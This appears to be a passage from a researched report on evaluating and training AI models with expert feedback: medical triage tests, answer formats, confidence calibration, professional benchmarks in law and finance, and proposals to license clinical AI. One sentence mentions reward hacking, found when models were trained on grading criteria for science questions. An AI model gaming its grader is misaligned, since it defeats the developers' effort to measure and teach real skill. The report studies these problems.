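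OpenAI objected to the test's format. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions and add context. OpenAI also said the product was then available to only a limited number of users and the company was still working on safety.

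### How the answer format changes the result

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the objection about format. They gave the original 60 cases, in one version each, to six models released in late 2025 or 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had a language model rewrite each case as a patient would write it, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. When a model answered in free text, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each matched its main recommendation to a letter, so both also judged their own answers.

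| Message | Form of answer | Accepted level of urgency | Emergencies rated below D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the answering instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

With the original prompt, all the missed emergencies came from the asthma case without measurements. On the same single version of each case, ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% overall and missed one of the four emergencies, so the newer models did about as well.

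The models scored worst when they answered in free text, but their answers were more careful than the "50% missed" figure implies. For the ketoacidosis case without measurements, they typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges often classed this advice as C, which also covers waiting two days. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D every time.

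The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In a separate experiment with an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues devised, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, and GPT-5.2 chose it in four. Both recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when they answered in free text. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper argued that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but the researchers now say that this isn't true in general.

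The researchers tested models other than ChatGPT Health. They also generated a new answer for each format instead of rescoring an old one, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. Their results still show that one headline rate is a poor summary of a model's safety.

Doctors disagree about the asthma case. A physician on the team reviewed a small sample of free-text answers, weighted towards difficult ones. The physician's own choice of urgency fell within the original study's accepted range on only six of 15 contested answers. The physician disagreed that the asthma patient, who could speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, needed to go to the emergency department immediately. One reviewer can't overturn the judgement of the three physicians who set the urgency levels, but the disagreement makes it less certain that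 all 28 asthma responses were mistakes.

Better instructions may recover some of the lost accuracy without any new training. When the researchers told the models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient needed to be seen, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% and GPT-5.4 reached 88.3%, though each figure comes from a single run. Both Claude models did slightly worse when they reasoned at length before answering, mostly because they overestimated urgency. This resembles the overreaction in the script concordance tests, but the differences are small and the researchers treat the pattern only as a hypothesis.

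### When information is missing

Models do worse when a case contains less information. In their free-text answers to the patient-style messages, the six models chose an accepted level of urgency in 84.7% of cases with measurements and 72.6% of cases without them. With measurements, the models overestimated urgency more than twice as often as they underestimated it, but without measurements they underestimated it slightly more often than they overestimated it.

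Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found a similar weakness at the start of a case when they tested 21 models on 29 written cases, revealing the information in stages. With all the information, the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they failed to produce an adequate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time, according to Medical Economics. In the runner's case, the model would have an ultrasound report by the final stage, but at the opening stage it would have to include a clot among the possible diagnoses based only on a sore calf after a hill run.

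Newer models generally did better in that study. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest combined score for clinical reasoning, at 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest, at 64%. The failure rate and combined scores cover only the models, and doctors also find the start of a case harder. In the Boston emergency study described earlier, o1's lead over the better of the two doctors was largest at triage, when the records contained the least information. So a model can be at its weakest when it has little information and still do better than a doctor.

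Fraile Navarro and colleagues searched 720 free-text answers for signs that the models asked for missing information, as a doctor can, and found a direct question in 37% of them. The rate ranged from 17% for Claude Opus to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. In 60% of answers, the models made their advice depend on a fact they didn't have, such as a glucose reading. These counts come from keyword searches, so they don't show whether the models asked about the right things.

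Conditional advice can be as good as a question. The runner can act on advice to get medical care today if she has recently travelled a long way, without having to reply to the model. But the model still has to identify travel as relevant. Advice to come back if the pain gets worse is also conditional, but it wouldn't have led to her clot being found in time.

OpenAI's June 2026 panel judged that the doctors whose replies it reviewed failed to ask for needed context more often than OpenAI's model did. The HealthBench physicians disagreed most often about criteria on seeking context. Doctors' feedback may therefore be an unreliable way to teach a model when to ask, even though asking is an ordinary part of their work.

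Members of the public make the problem harder because they may not know which facts matter. The triage cases were written in the first person, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that few patients would be so precise, giving exact durations and a count of inhaler doses. Rewriting the cases in everyday language made the models' answers only slightly worse when they answered by choosing a letter. However, the rewrites kept every fact, so they tested the effect of patients' phrasing but not of missing information.

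The difference can be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that patients like the runner mention a flight only if asked. The model asks about travel 60% of the time, patients answer correctly 90% of the time, and 80% of those who answer correctly follow the advice. The model would then get 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43%, of these patients to a scan. It might score nearly 100% on a test that put the flight in the opening message and graded only its advice.

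Studies with real users can measure this loss. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses the *Nature Medicine* triage study and a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues that tested models as medical assistants for the general public. Ranji argues that the tools' performance in real-world triage matters most, and says clinicians currently do better there. Google's AMIE did well when it questioned real patients before their appointments, but it was designed to conduct such interviews, so its success doesn't show that a general chatbot would ask the same questions.

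Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test that falls between written cases and real users. The patient's answers would be written in advance, and the model would receive each one only if it asked the relevant question. In the runner's case, the script would include the flight, but the model would learn of it only if it asked about travel. They consider this the most important experiment missing from their field, including their own work.

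### Whether stated confidence is informative

A model that can't resolve a case could still help by giving a confidence level with its answer. Its confidence is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A doctor or patient could then check the uncertain answers and rely more on the rest.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots' confidence ratings gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong. In each test, a chatbot received one message with all the relevant facts, chose one of four levels of urgency and rated its confidence. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots underestimated. A clinician who reviewed only the roughly 73 answers with lower confidence would have found none of these emergencies.

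The result covers one specialty and one way of asking. A chatbot that must choose from a few words may default to "high", and a finer scale might reveal more. But the chatbots are recent, and the pattern fits the overconfidence that McCoy and colleagues found in older models with a different kind of test.

Little direct evidence shows whether preference training improves or worsens how models handle such cases. ICT&Health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, an article about the script concordance research, reports that some methods of tuning models to be more helpful increased their overconfidence. A convincing test would compare the same model before and after such training, because separate models differ in many other ways.

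Preference training could make a model sound more or less confident. If reviewers choose the more assured of two equally accurate answers, the model learns to sound sure. OpenAI's physicians also note when an answer sounds too confident, and a rubric could deduct points for that. But a reviewer who sees one answer about the runner can judge only whether its tone seems reasonable. Measuring calibration requires comparing the model's confidence with how often it was right across many answers.

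Developers could train for calibration directly by having the model state a probability p that its answer is right, and applying a penalty:

penalty = (p − y)²

The penalty is (p − y)², where p is the model's stated probability that its answer is right, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose a model is right about 70% of the time on one kind of case. If it always gives 100%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. If it gives 70%, the average is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the lowest it can get without becoming more accurate. The model therefore does best by stating its real chance of being right.

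This works only as well as the reference standard that supplies y. If y comes from a panel of doctors, the model learns how likely the doctors are to agree with it. Four of the five doctors who read the runner's message called her injury a strain, so a model trained on such verdicts could assign "strain" 80% confidence and be perfectly calibrated to the panel. To learn how often runners like her have a clot, it would need to be trained on the results of their scans.

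## Evidence from law, finance and other professions

AI developers also pay lawyers, accountants and scientists to review models' work. Their feedback could be easier or harder to learn from than doctors' feedback, depending on whether the work can be checked. An accountant can check a tax bill within minutes, but a client may never learn whether settling a lawsuit was the right decision.

### Three tests written by professionals

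Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI built *PRBench*, a counterpart to HealthBench for law and finance. The 182 professionals who wrote its 1,100 tasks drew on their own work and on questions from clients. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance specialists had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. To make the points less arbitrary, the writers first chose a level of importance for each criterion, such as "critically important", and then a number within that level's range.

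*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) collects 80 longer tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. These are jobs a professional might give a junior colleague, such as writing a memo on whether a vaccine fund's way of raising money would work for other causes. Each task took its writer 10 to 20 hours, including writing the criteria and marking three models' answers.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the spreadsheet, report or other product a professional made in response. The work takes a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 tasks, other practitioners compared the professional's product with models' versions without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour.

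| Test | Who wrote the tasks | How well experts agreed | Best score at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | 182 lawyers and finance specialists | Kappa of 0.59 on whether answers met criteria | 51% in finance, 50% in law |
| ProfBench | 38 people, most with a PhD or MBA | Kappa of 0.91 on whether answers met criteria | 65.9% (GPT-5) |
| GDPval | Practitioners with 14 years' experience on average | Same verdict in 71% of comparisons | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1) |

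Only GDPval compares models with professionals. Nobody marked lawyers' answers against PRBench's criteria, so a score of 50% could be better or worse than a typical lawyer's. On the half of PRBench's tasks that were hardest for models, the best scores were 39% in finance and 37% in law.

GDPval's result also reflects presentation, not just professional judgement. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose when Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its files for formatting faults, among other things, and let it choose the best of several attempts. They attribute a gain of 5 percentage points to the new instructions, which taught the model nothing about accountancy or law.

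### What the experts agreed on

Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, the results page for PRBench, reports that two experts gave the same verdict 79.6% of the time, which is close to the 77.5% for HealthBench's physicians. PRBench's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is much higher (0.59 against 0.36), but mostly for a statistical reason. It implies that PRBench's verdicts split about evenly, so its experts would agree by chance less often than the physicians, whose verdicts were mostly "met".

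ProfBench's much higher figure probably comes from how its writers worded the criteria. One criterion requires an answer to state that breaching the vaccine fund's liquidity policy could harm the fund's credit rating. A reader can check for that statement without deciding whether it belongs in the memo, or even seeing the original request. Choosing the criteria was harder, and reviewers marked 41.4% of them as needing improvement at some stage.

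GDPval's practitioners had to weigh every aspect of two pieces of work at once. If ties were rare, two people choosing at random would agree about half the time, so 71% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.4. When other experts re-rated tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they judged GPT-5's work to be better in about 23% of their ratings.

The same pattern appeared in medicine, where physicians applying stated criteria agreed with each other more than psychiatrists judging broad qualities did. These figures therefore depend heavily on the question the developers asked, and they can't show that finance specialists agree about finance more than doctors agree about medicine.

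High agreement among experts also helps training only if the grader can reproduce their verdicts. On PRBench, the model that Akyürek and colleagues chose as grader agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. On ProfBench, the best grader's verdicts had an F1 score of 79.2 out of 100 against the experts'. Two experts with a kappa of 0.91 would have an F1 score of around 95 against each other if met and unmet criteria were about equally common. Training on ProfBench's criteria with the best grader would therefore lose much of the experts' consistency.

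### Scores in 2026

Scores on PRBench's legal tasks have risen less than the general progress of models might suggest. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 leads Scale Labs' leaderboard with 61.6%. GPT-6 Astra scores 48.4%, about the same as the much older GPT-5 (49.0%). The leaderboard appears to cover all 500 legal tasks, because its score for GPT-5 Pro matches the original full-set result.

Akyürek and colleagues found in 2025 that newer models steadily did better. The later scores don't fit that pattern, but GPT-6 Astra could still be better at law than GPT-5. The test's criteria may leave out what the newer model does better, or the grader, o4-mini, may fail to detect it. Grading practising lawyers' answers in the same way would help to show whether the test is hard or flawed.

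Search tools also helped less consistently than they did in the medical system MDIA. Web search raised o3's score on PRBench's harder legal tasks from 35.2% to 39.8%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the harder finance tasks from 26.6% to 20.7%. Akyürek and colleagues found that models often relied on the sources they retrieved and failed to give a cohesive answer.

The newest GDPval figures are harder to compare with the first ones. *LLM Benchmark Watch*, a news summary, reports a score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5. If this measures wins and ties against professionals, models have improved greatly since Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%. But the summary isn't a reliable source, because it dates GPT-5.5's launch to August 2026, when OpenAI had already published physicians' ratings of a GPT-5.5 model in June.

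Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* compares models with one another on a version of the GDPval test. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares pairs of answers, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a fixed rating of 1600. Such ratings usually follow a rescaled Bradley-Terry model, in which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss, so Claude Opus 5.5 should beat the DeepSeek model in about 82% of comparisons. The rating doesn't measure how often the model would beat an accountant or a lawyer.

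### Training on other professionals' feedback

Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal and tax reference works, claims to have built a model that "thinks and reasons like a lawyer". Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, describe how the company further trained an open-source model on its own publications. Hundreds of experts evaluated the model's outputs and identified its failures.

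The company reports that its model scored 35.2% on PRBench's harder legal tasks, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5.5, 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 ran without its reasoning mode, while the Thomson model used extra computation when answering. GPT-5 Pro had already scored 37% on these tasks in 2025, though small differences in testing could explain that gap. On two other legal tests, at least one of the three rivals beat the Thomson model.

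Even a clear lead would not show what the experts had contributed, because the company doesn't report how the open-source model it started from scored on these tests, or how its own model would have done with the publications but without the reviews. OpenAI's account of its physicians' work has the same gap. In another of the company's comparisons, the Thomson model could search Thomson Reuters' legal databases while its rivals searched the web, so better sources could explain its advantage.

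GDPval provides more direct evidence. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to compare two pieces of work as a practitioner would. The model agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. A model can therefore come fairly close to practitioners' preferences across many occupations. However, the result doesn't show how much of this ability came from the training, and recognising the better of two contracts is easier than writing one.

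The tutoring study by Cho and colleagues did test replies to new pupils, but it changed only GPT-4o's instructions, not the model itself. Training on criteria also risks reward hacking outside medicine, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with science questions.

PRBench would allow a better experiment because its tasks and criteria are public. Researchers could train one copy of a small model on the lawyers' criteria and another on criteria written by a language model, leaving some areas of law out of the training. Lawyers who didn't help write the criteria could then compare the two copies' answers without a rubric. If they preferred the first copy's answers in the areas left out, that would be evidence that the lawyers' criteria had taught the model something general.

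### Which kinds of work are easier to learn from

Suppose a woman sells her bakery. An accountant calculates the tax, a lawyer reviews the contract, and a financial adviser tells her how to invest the money. When the buyer withholds the last payment, another lawyer advises her on whether to sue.

| Work | When the result is known | Written standards | Likely agreement among experts | Does the case fit in a document? |
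|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculation | Almost at once | Tax law and official guidance | High | Yes, if her records are complete |
| Contract review | At once for a missing clause, perhaps years later for a harmful one | Statutes, checklists and standard clauses | High on what the contract contains, lower on which risks to accept | Mostly |
| Litigation strategy | Months or years later, and only for the option she chose | Detailed on procedure, thin on when to settle | Moderate at best | Partly |
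| Investment advice | Years later, with a large element of luck | Detailed on risk and disclosure, silent on which investment will do best | Low on what markets will do | Her finances do, but her reaction to a loss may not |

The entries on agreement are inferences from the kind of work, since PRBench's kappa combines all its topics.

Each feature helps for a different reason. A quick outcome can reveal mistakes that most experts share, which their agreement would hide. Written standards make it easier to state a criterion and to check it. When experts agree, the model needs fewer examples to separate their judgement from noise. And if the whole case fits in a document, the model sees what the expert saw, so it doesn't learn to invent the missing facts, as the models trained on doctors' edits did. (Quick and reliable outcomes also matter for whether people develop sound intuition.)

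Tax calculation does best on all four features, but it also needs expert feedback the least. The tax on the bakery's $250,000 gain, at an invented flat rate of 20%, is $50,000, and a developer can train a model on that answer without asking an accountant to rate anything. An accountant's judgement matters more in deciding whether part of the price is really payment for the owner's promise to advise the buyer, which the law may tax differently. Tax advice can be difficult for models. On a group of PRBench's finance criteria about international corporate tax, the best model scored 76% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 34%.

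Contract review probably best combines a need for experts with a way to check their work. A second lawyer can quickly confirm, for example, that a contract has no clause on late payment by the buyer. Hron and Schwarz chose a similar task, the structured review of many documents, for their model's first use because it has a "clear, measurable accuracy standard". But a contract alone doesn't show whether the seller should accept a weak clause to keep the buyer interested.

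Litigation outcomes are much less informative. If the bakery owner settles for $60,000, nobody finds out what a court would have awarded, so a model can be trained only on the result of the strategy that was chosen. Lawyers also choose strategies to suit their cases. If they settle the weak ones and take the strong ones to court, going to court will look like a better strategy than it is.

Investment results come in regularly, but luck makes an adviser's skill hard to measure. If an adviser's choices beat the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over n years has a standard error of 10 ÷ √n points. It would take 100 years for the 2-point advantage to be twice the standard error. A developer could combine many advisers' results, but this helps less if the advisers favour the same shares, because their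 results rise and fall together.

Expert feedback is therefore easiest to verify in fields where developers often don't need it. Developers depend on it more in litigation and investment, where a model trained to agree with experts may learn their shared errors without anyone noticing.

### What the tests leave out

A legal client may not say which state or country she is in, just as the runner didn't mention her flight, the crucial fact in her case. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their writers to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, partly to make the criteria less subjective. The hints make marking fairer, but they remove a question that a lawyer would normally have to ask.

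About 30% of PRBench's tasks are multi-turn conversations, but these don't test how well a model asks questions either. The professionals held the conversations with other models, and the model being tested writes only the final reply. It may receive a useful fact because another model asked for it.

To test the effect of missing context, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse against the professionals because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models in the triage results also did worse without measurements, although here the researchers removed mostly guidance rather than facts about a client. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may cope better.

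On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell as the tasks got longer. Even the long tasks come with full instructions and require only one submission. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that requires communication between people, extensive tacit knowledge or proprietary software. A model can therefore do well without negotiating or finding out, for example, that a bakery owner would accept a lower price from a buyer who kept her staff.

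Tests of complete freelance jobs cover more of the work. Akyürek and colleagues mention two related tests: SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance software engineering jobs, and the Remote Labor Index, which measures how far AI could automate remote work. But a freelance job usually starts with a written brief, so the client has already decided part of what she wants.

Somebody also has to take responsibility for the result, which reduces the time a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time for a professional who reviews the model's work and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

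expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

The expected time for a task is the model's working time, plus the review time, plus the time the professional would need alone multiplied by one minus the model's win rate. For GPT-5, this is about 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, compared with 404 without the model. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the professional, but the whole process was only 1.12 times faster. If the win rate rose to 0.85 and reviews took as long as before, the process would be about 2.3 times faster than the professional working alone.

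The estimate leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of the GPT-5 work that lost to a professional's as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so no more than about 2% of all its work was rated catastrophic after losing. The experts didn't rate the professionals' losing work this way, so the figures don't show whether professionals make such mistakes less often. A professional who stays with a client for months may also have time to notice and correct a mistake, but GDPval's comparisons end when the work is delivered.

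## How training a doctor differs from training a model

Medical schools and hospitals teach doctors on a limited number of cases, correct their work, and then trust them with patients whose cases no teacher has reviewed. A model trained on expert feedback likewise has to handle cases that no expert has reviewed. The comparison matters for policy as well as training, because several groups now want regulators to examine and license clinical AI much as they do doctors.

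| Stage | Doctor | Model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Lectures and textbooks | Pretraining on an enormous body of text | The model processes far more text but never meets a patient |
| Worked examples | A teacher works through a case | Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | The student can ask about a step the teacher skipped |
| Supervised practice | Residency, in which senior doctors review decisions | Reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores answers | The resident hears reasons and sees some results, while the model gets a number |
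| Test | Licensing exams | Benchmarks such as HealthBench | The people who take the exam have much more in common than knowledge |

The comparison is right on the central point. People trust doctors on cases that nobody has reviewed, so a lack of review is not enough reason to distrust a model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reasons this way in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper says, "Clinicians are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter" (quoted in Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*).

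But doctors' success shows only that people can apply what they learned from reviewed cases to new ones under the conditions of medical training. Whether a model can do the same depends on which of those conditions matter and whether its own training provides them.

### What a correction teaches

Suppose a resident sees the runner with the sore calf and diagnoses a strain. The resident can press the calf, measure both legs and watch her walk. The supervisor asks whether she has been sitting still for long periods. When the resident asks why that matters, the supervisor explains that blood clots more easily when it moves slowly through the legs. From that one exchange, the resident can work out that the same question applies to a lorry driver or a man with his leg in plaster. The next day, the resident can look up the result of the runner's scan.

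In reinforcement learning, the model gets only a number, which doesn't identify the sentence that earned the points or explain why it deserved them.

During training, a model may generate 16 answers to the same question, far more attempts than a resident gets with one patient. This volume makes up for some of what the model's training lacks compared with a resident's. Pretraining may also have covered the link between slow-moving blood and clots, in which case feedback only needs to train the model to include the relevant question in its replies.

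Developers can also give a model the experts' reasons, by putting their explanations into its instructions or by storing their corrections as rules, as in the system for cancer trial records. In ordinary rubric training, though, developers give the doctor's criteria only to the grader, not to the model being trained.

### When experience leads to good judgement

Doctors don't always get good feedback either, and psychologists have found that experience produces sound judgement only in certain conditions. Daniel Kahneman studied errors in judgement, while Gary Klein studied how people such as firefighters make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to explain why their two fields viewed experts so differently.

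They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues to what is happening or will happen next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The expert's confidence isn't enough, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

One published example is a physician in the early twentieth century who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself. He got plenty of feedback, but all of it supported the wrong conclusion that he could spot typhoid early.

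Doctors also sometimes get no feedback. If an emergency doctor sends the runner home and another hospital finds her clot a week later, the first doctor may never hear about it and may remember the case as a correctly diagnosed strain.

Reinforcement learning gives a model more practice and quick feedback than any doctor could get. But the feedback reflects doctors' criteria, including the errors they share, rather than whether the patient had a clot. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, a model trained on scan results would have more trustworthy intuitions about clots than one trained on doctors' opinions of its replies.

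The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that the kind of practice matters as well as the amount. He used the term deliberate practice for repeated work on a specific weakness, at the edge of the learner's ability and with immediate feedback. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993), Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer estimated that the best violin students at a Berlin academy had practised alone for about 7,400 hours by age 18. The figure was about 5,300 hours for good students and about 3,400 for future music teachers.

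Reinforcement learning is closer to deliberate practice than most of a doctor's working day is. The model attempts the same task repeatedly and gets a score each time. GRPO also concentrates training on questions at the edge of the model's ability, because the model learns nothing from a question if all its answers earn the same reward. A doctor seeing a fiftieth routine case of calf pain doesn't get this kind of practice.

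Researchers dispute how much of the difference in people's performance deliberate practice explains. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined the results of earlier studies and found that deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games and 21% in music, but less than 1% in professions. The figure for professions may be low partly because performance at work is hard to measure.

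Longer experience doesn't reliably make doctors better. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 evaluations. Doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure in 32 of them, and better on every measure in only one. Many of the evaluations tested doctors' knowledge or whether they followed current standards, which favours recent graduates.

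*Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) compared death rates among the patients of younger and older doctors. After adjusting for differences between patients, it found that 10.8% of those whose doctor was under 40 died within 30 days, compared with 12.1% of those whose doctor was 60 or older. It found no such pattern among doctors who treated large numbers of patients, so regular practice may prevent a decline in skill. The study was observational, so other differences between younger and older doctors could also explain the result.

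### One case says little about the next

In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka reported how physicians worked through simulated cases. They found that a physician's performance on one case poorly predicted their performance on another. Researchers call this case specificity.

Borgohain and Mariathas cite Norman and colleagues' later study of 6,342 medical students, in which about 80% of the error variance came from individual questions. Error variance is the variation in scores that doesn't reflect a lasting difference between students. If most of it comes from single questions, even two questions about the same patient can give different impressions of a student's ability. Borgohain and Mariathas note that this figure is close to the 81.8% of variance in HealthBench that depends on the particular case. The match may be a coincidence, because the first figure describes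 students' answers and the HealthBench figure describes physicians' marking.

Examiners deal with case specificity by using many cases. If doctors' scores on any two cases have an average correlation of r, the reliability of a test with n cases is

reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Reliability here is the expected correlation between doctors' scores on this test and their scores on another test with the same number of cases. Suppose r, the correlation between doctors' scores on any two cases, is 0.2 (an invented figure). Reliability is then 0.20 for one case, 0.56 for five and 0.83 for 20. On that assumption, the five management cases on which o1-preview outscored doctors would be too few to rank individual doctors with much confidence.

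Performance on one case could be more or less correlated with performance on another for models than for doctors. A model's performance can also depend on details that would hardly affect a doctor, such as whether it has to answer with a single letter. Testers therefore need to vary the wording and format of a model's cases as well as their medical content.

### What an exam takes for granted

Doctors' exam results predict their patients' outcomes to some extent. In *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (2014), Norcini, Boulet and colleagues studied 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attacks or heart failure. The 2,525 doctors in charge had trained abroad and taken the US exam in clinical knowledge. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about a 4% lower risk of death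 for the doctor's patients.

The exam didn't measure everything that contributed to that difference. The doctors in the study could presumably also notice that a patient was sweating or embarrassed, remember what she had said that morning, and phone a colleague when unsure. They had also worked under supervision. An exam can usefully compare candidates without testing these abilities because nearly all candidates have them. A model can get the same score without them, so a relationship measured in doctors may not hold for models. Some models had trouble when researchers removed the expected answer from exam questions, which suggests that even the knowledge behind a score can differ.

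Doctors don't fully have all these abilities either. A doctor has to recognise a doubtful case to ask for help at the right moment. Meyer, Payne and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, gave 118 physicians two easier and two harder written cases. The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell much less, from 7.2 to 6.4 out of ten. The psychiatric triage chatbots had a similar fault, as they rated their confidence "high" for almost all their answers.

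### Independence one task at a time

Hospitals use more than exams to decide when a doctor can work without supervision. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, proposed in *Entrustability of Professional Activities and Competency-Based Training* (2005) that supervisors make this decision separately for each unit of professional work, called an entrustable professional activity. On the scale educators commonly use, a trainee progresses from watching, to acting with a supervisor in the room, to acting with one close by, to acting alone, to supervising others. A resident might assess sore calves alone but still need a supervisor in the room to drain an infected knee.

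A general chatbot usually starts working without supervision on all its tasks at once. When a company releases it to the public, the same model can answer the runner, the man on warfarin and someone in a psychiatric crisis, even if it has done much better on some of those tasks than on others. The company can make it refuse some requests or refer some people to a doctor, but no supervisor checks the remaining answers before people act on them.

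Mistakenly trusting a model can also affect more people than mistakenly trusting a doctor in training. If a hospital trusts a resident too early, the errors affect that resident's patients, but a fault in a model can affect everyone who brings it the same kind of case.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 runners have a clot and doctors miss 20% of the clots, independently of one another. They send 2,000 runners home. If all 2,000 see a second doctor, the second doctors find 1,600 of the clots and miss 400. Now suppose a model also misses 20%, because it always reassures people whose pain began during exercise. If those 2,000 runners ask the model again, it reassures them again and misses all 2,000 clots. The real difference would be smaller, because doctors share some errors and a model's answers vary between attempts.

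When a model repeats the same fault for every user, a developer who finds and fixes it also corrects it for every user, whereas nobody can retrain every doctor in a week.

### Licensing and a residency for AI

Some researchers want the law to put AI through the stages of medical training. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) report that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. They argue that generative AI, which can do many tasks, needs a licence more like a clinician's. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, has published their comparison of the two systems.

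Under their proposal, an AI system would first pass "national board examinations" and then complete a "residency", a supervised pilot in accredited centres. Its licence would specify what it could do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. It would retake updated tests every year, and a board could put it on probation or revoke its licence. Supervising clinicians and hospitals would be liable for its higher-risk work, and developers would take on more of the liability as it gained autonomy.

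In April 2026 Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a related proposal in *JAMA*, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*. (Emanuel also co-wrote the later *JAMA* essay on AI working independently.) Bergman told Penn LDI that a system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US licensing exam. It would then see a set number of patients in a clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases. A system that succeeded might get a licence to take histories and recommend next steps in that clinic, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last a year or two.

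The case for licensing is most persuasive where patients have no doctor. Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians, so people wait weeks or drive hours. He argues that giving AI to the remaining doctors can't make up for a national shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, and that only systems that do some of the work alone would add enough capacity. Without such a system, a patient at that clinic may wait three weeks, and a clot could kill her in that time.

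The supervised period would also give clinicians evidence they can't get from written cases. They could see whether the system asked the runner about her flight, and follow up with her later to check whether its advice was right.

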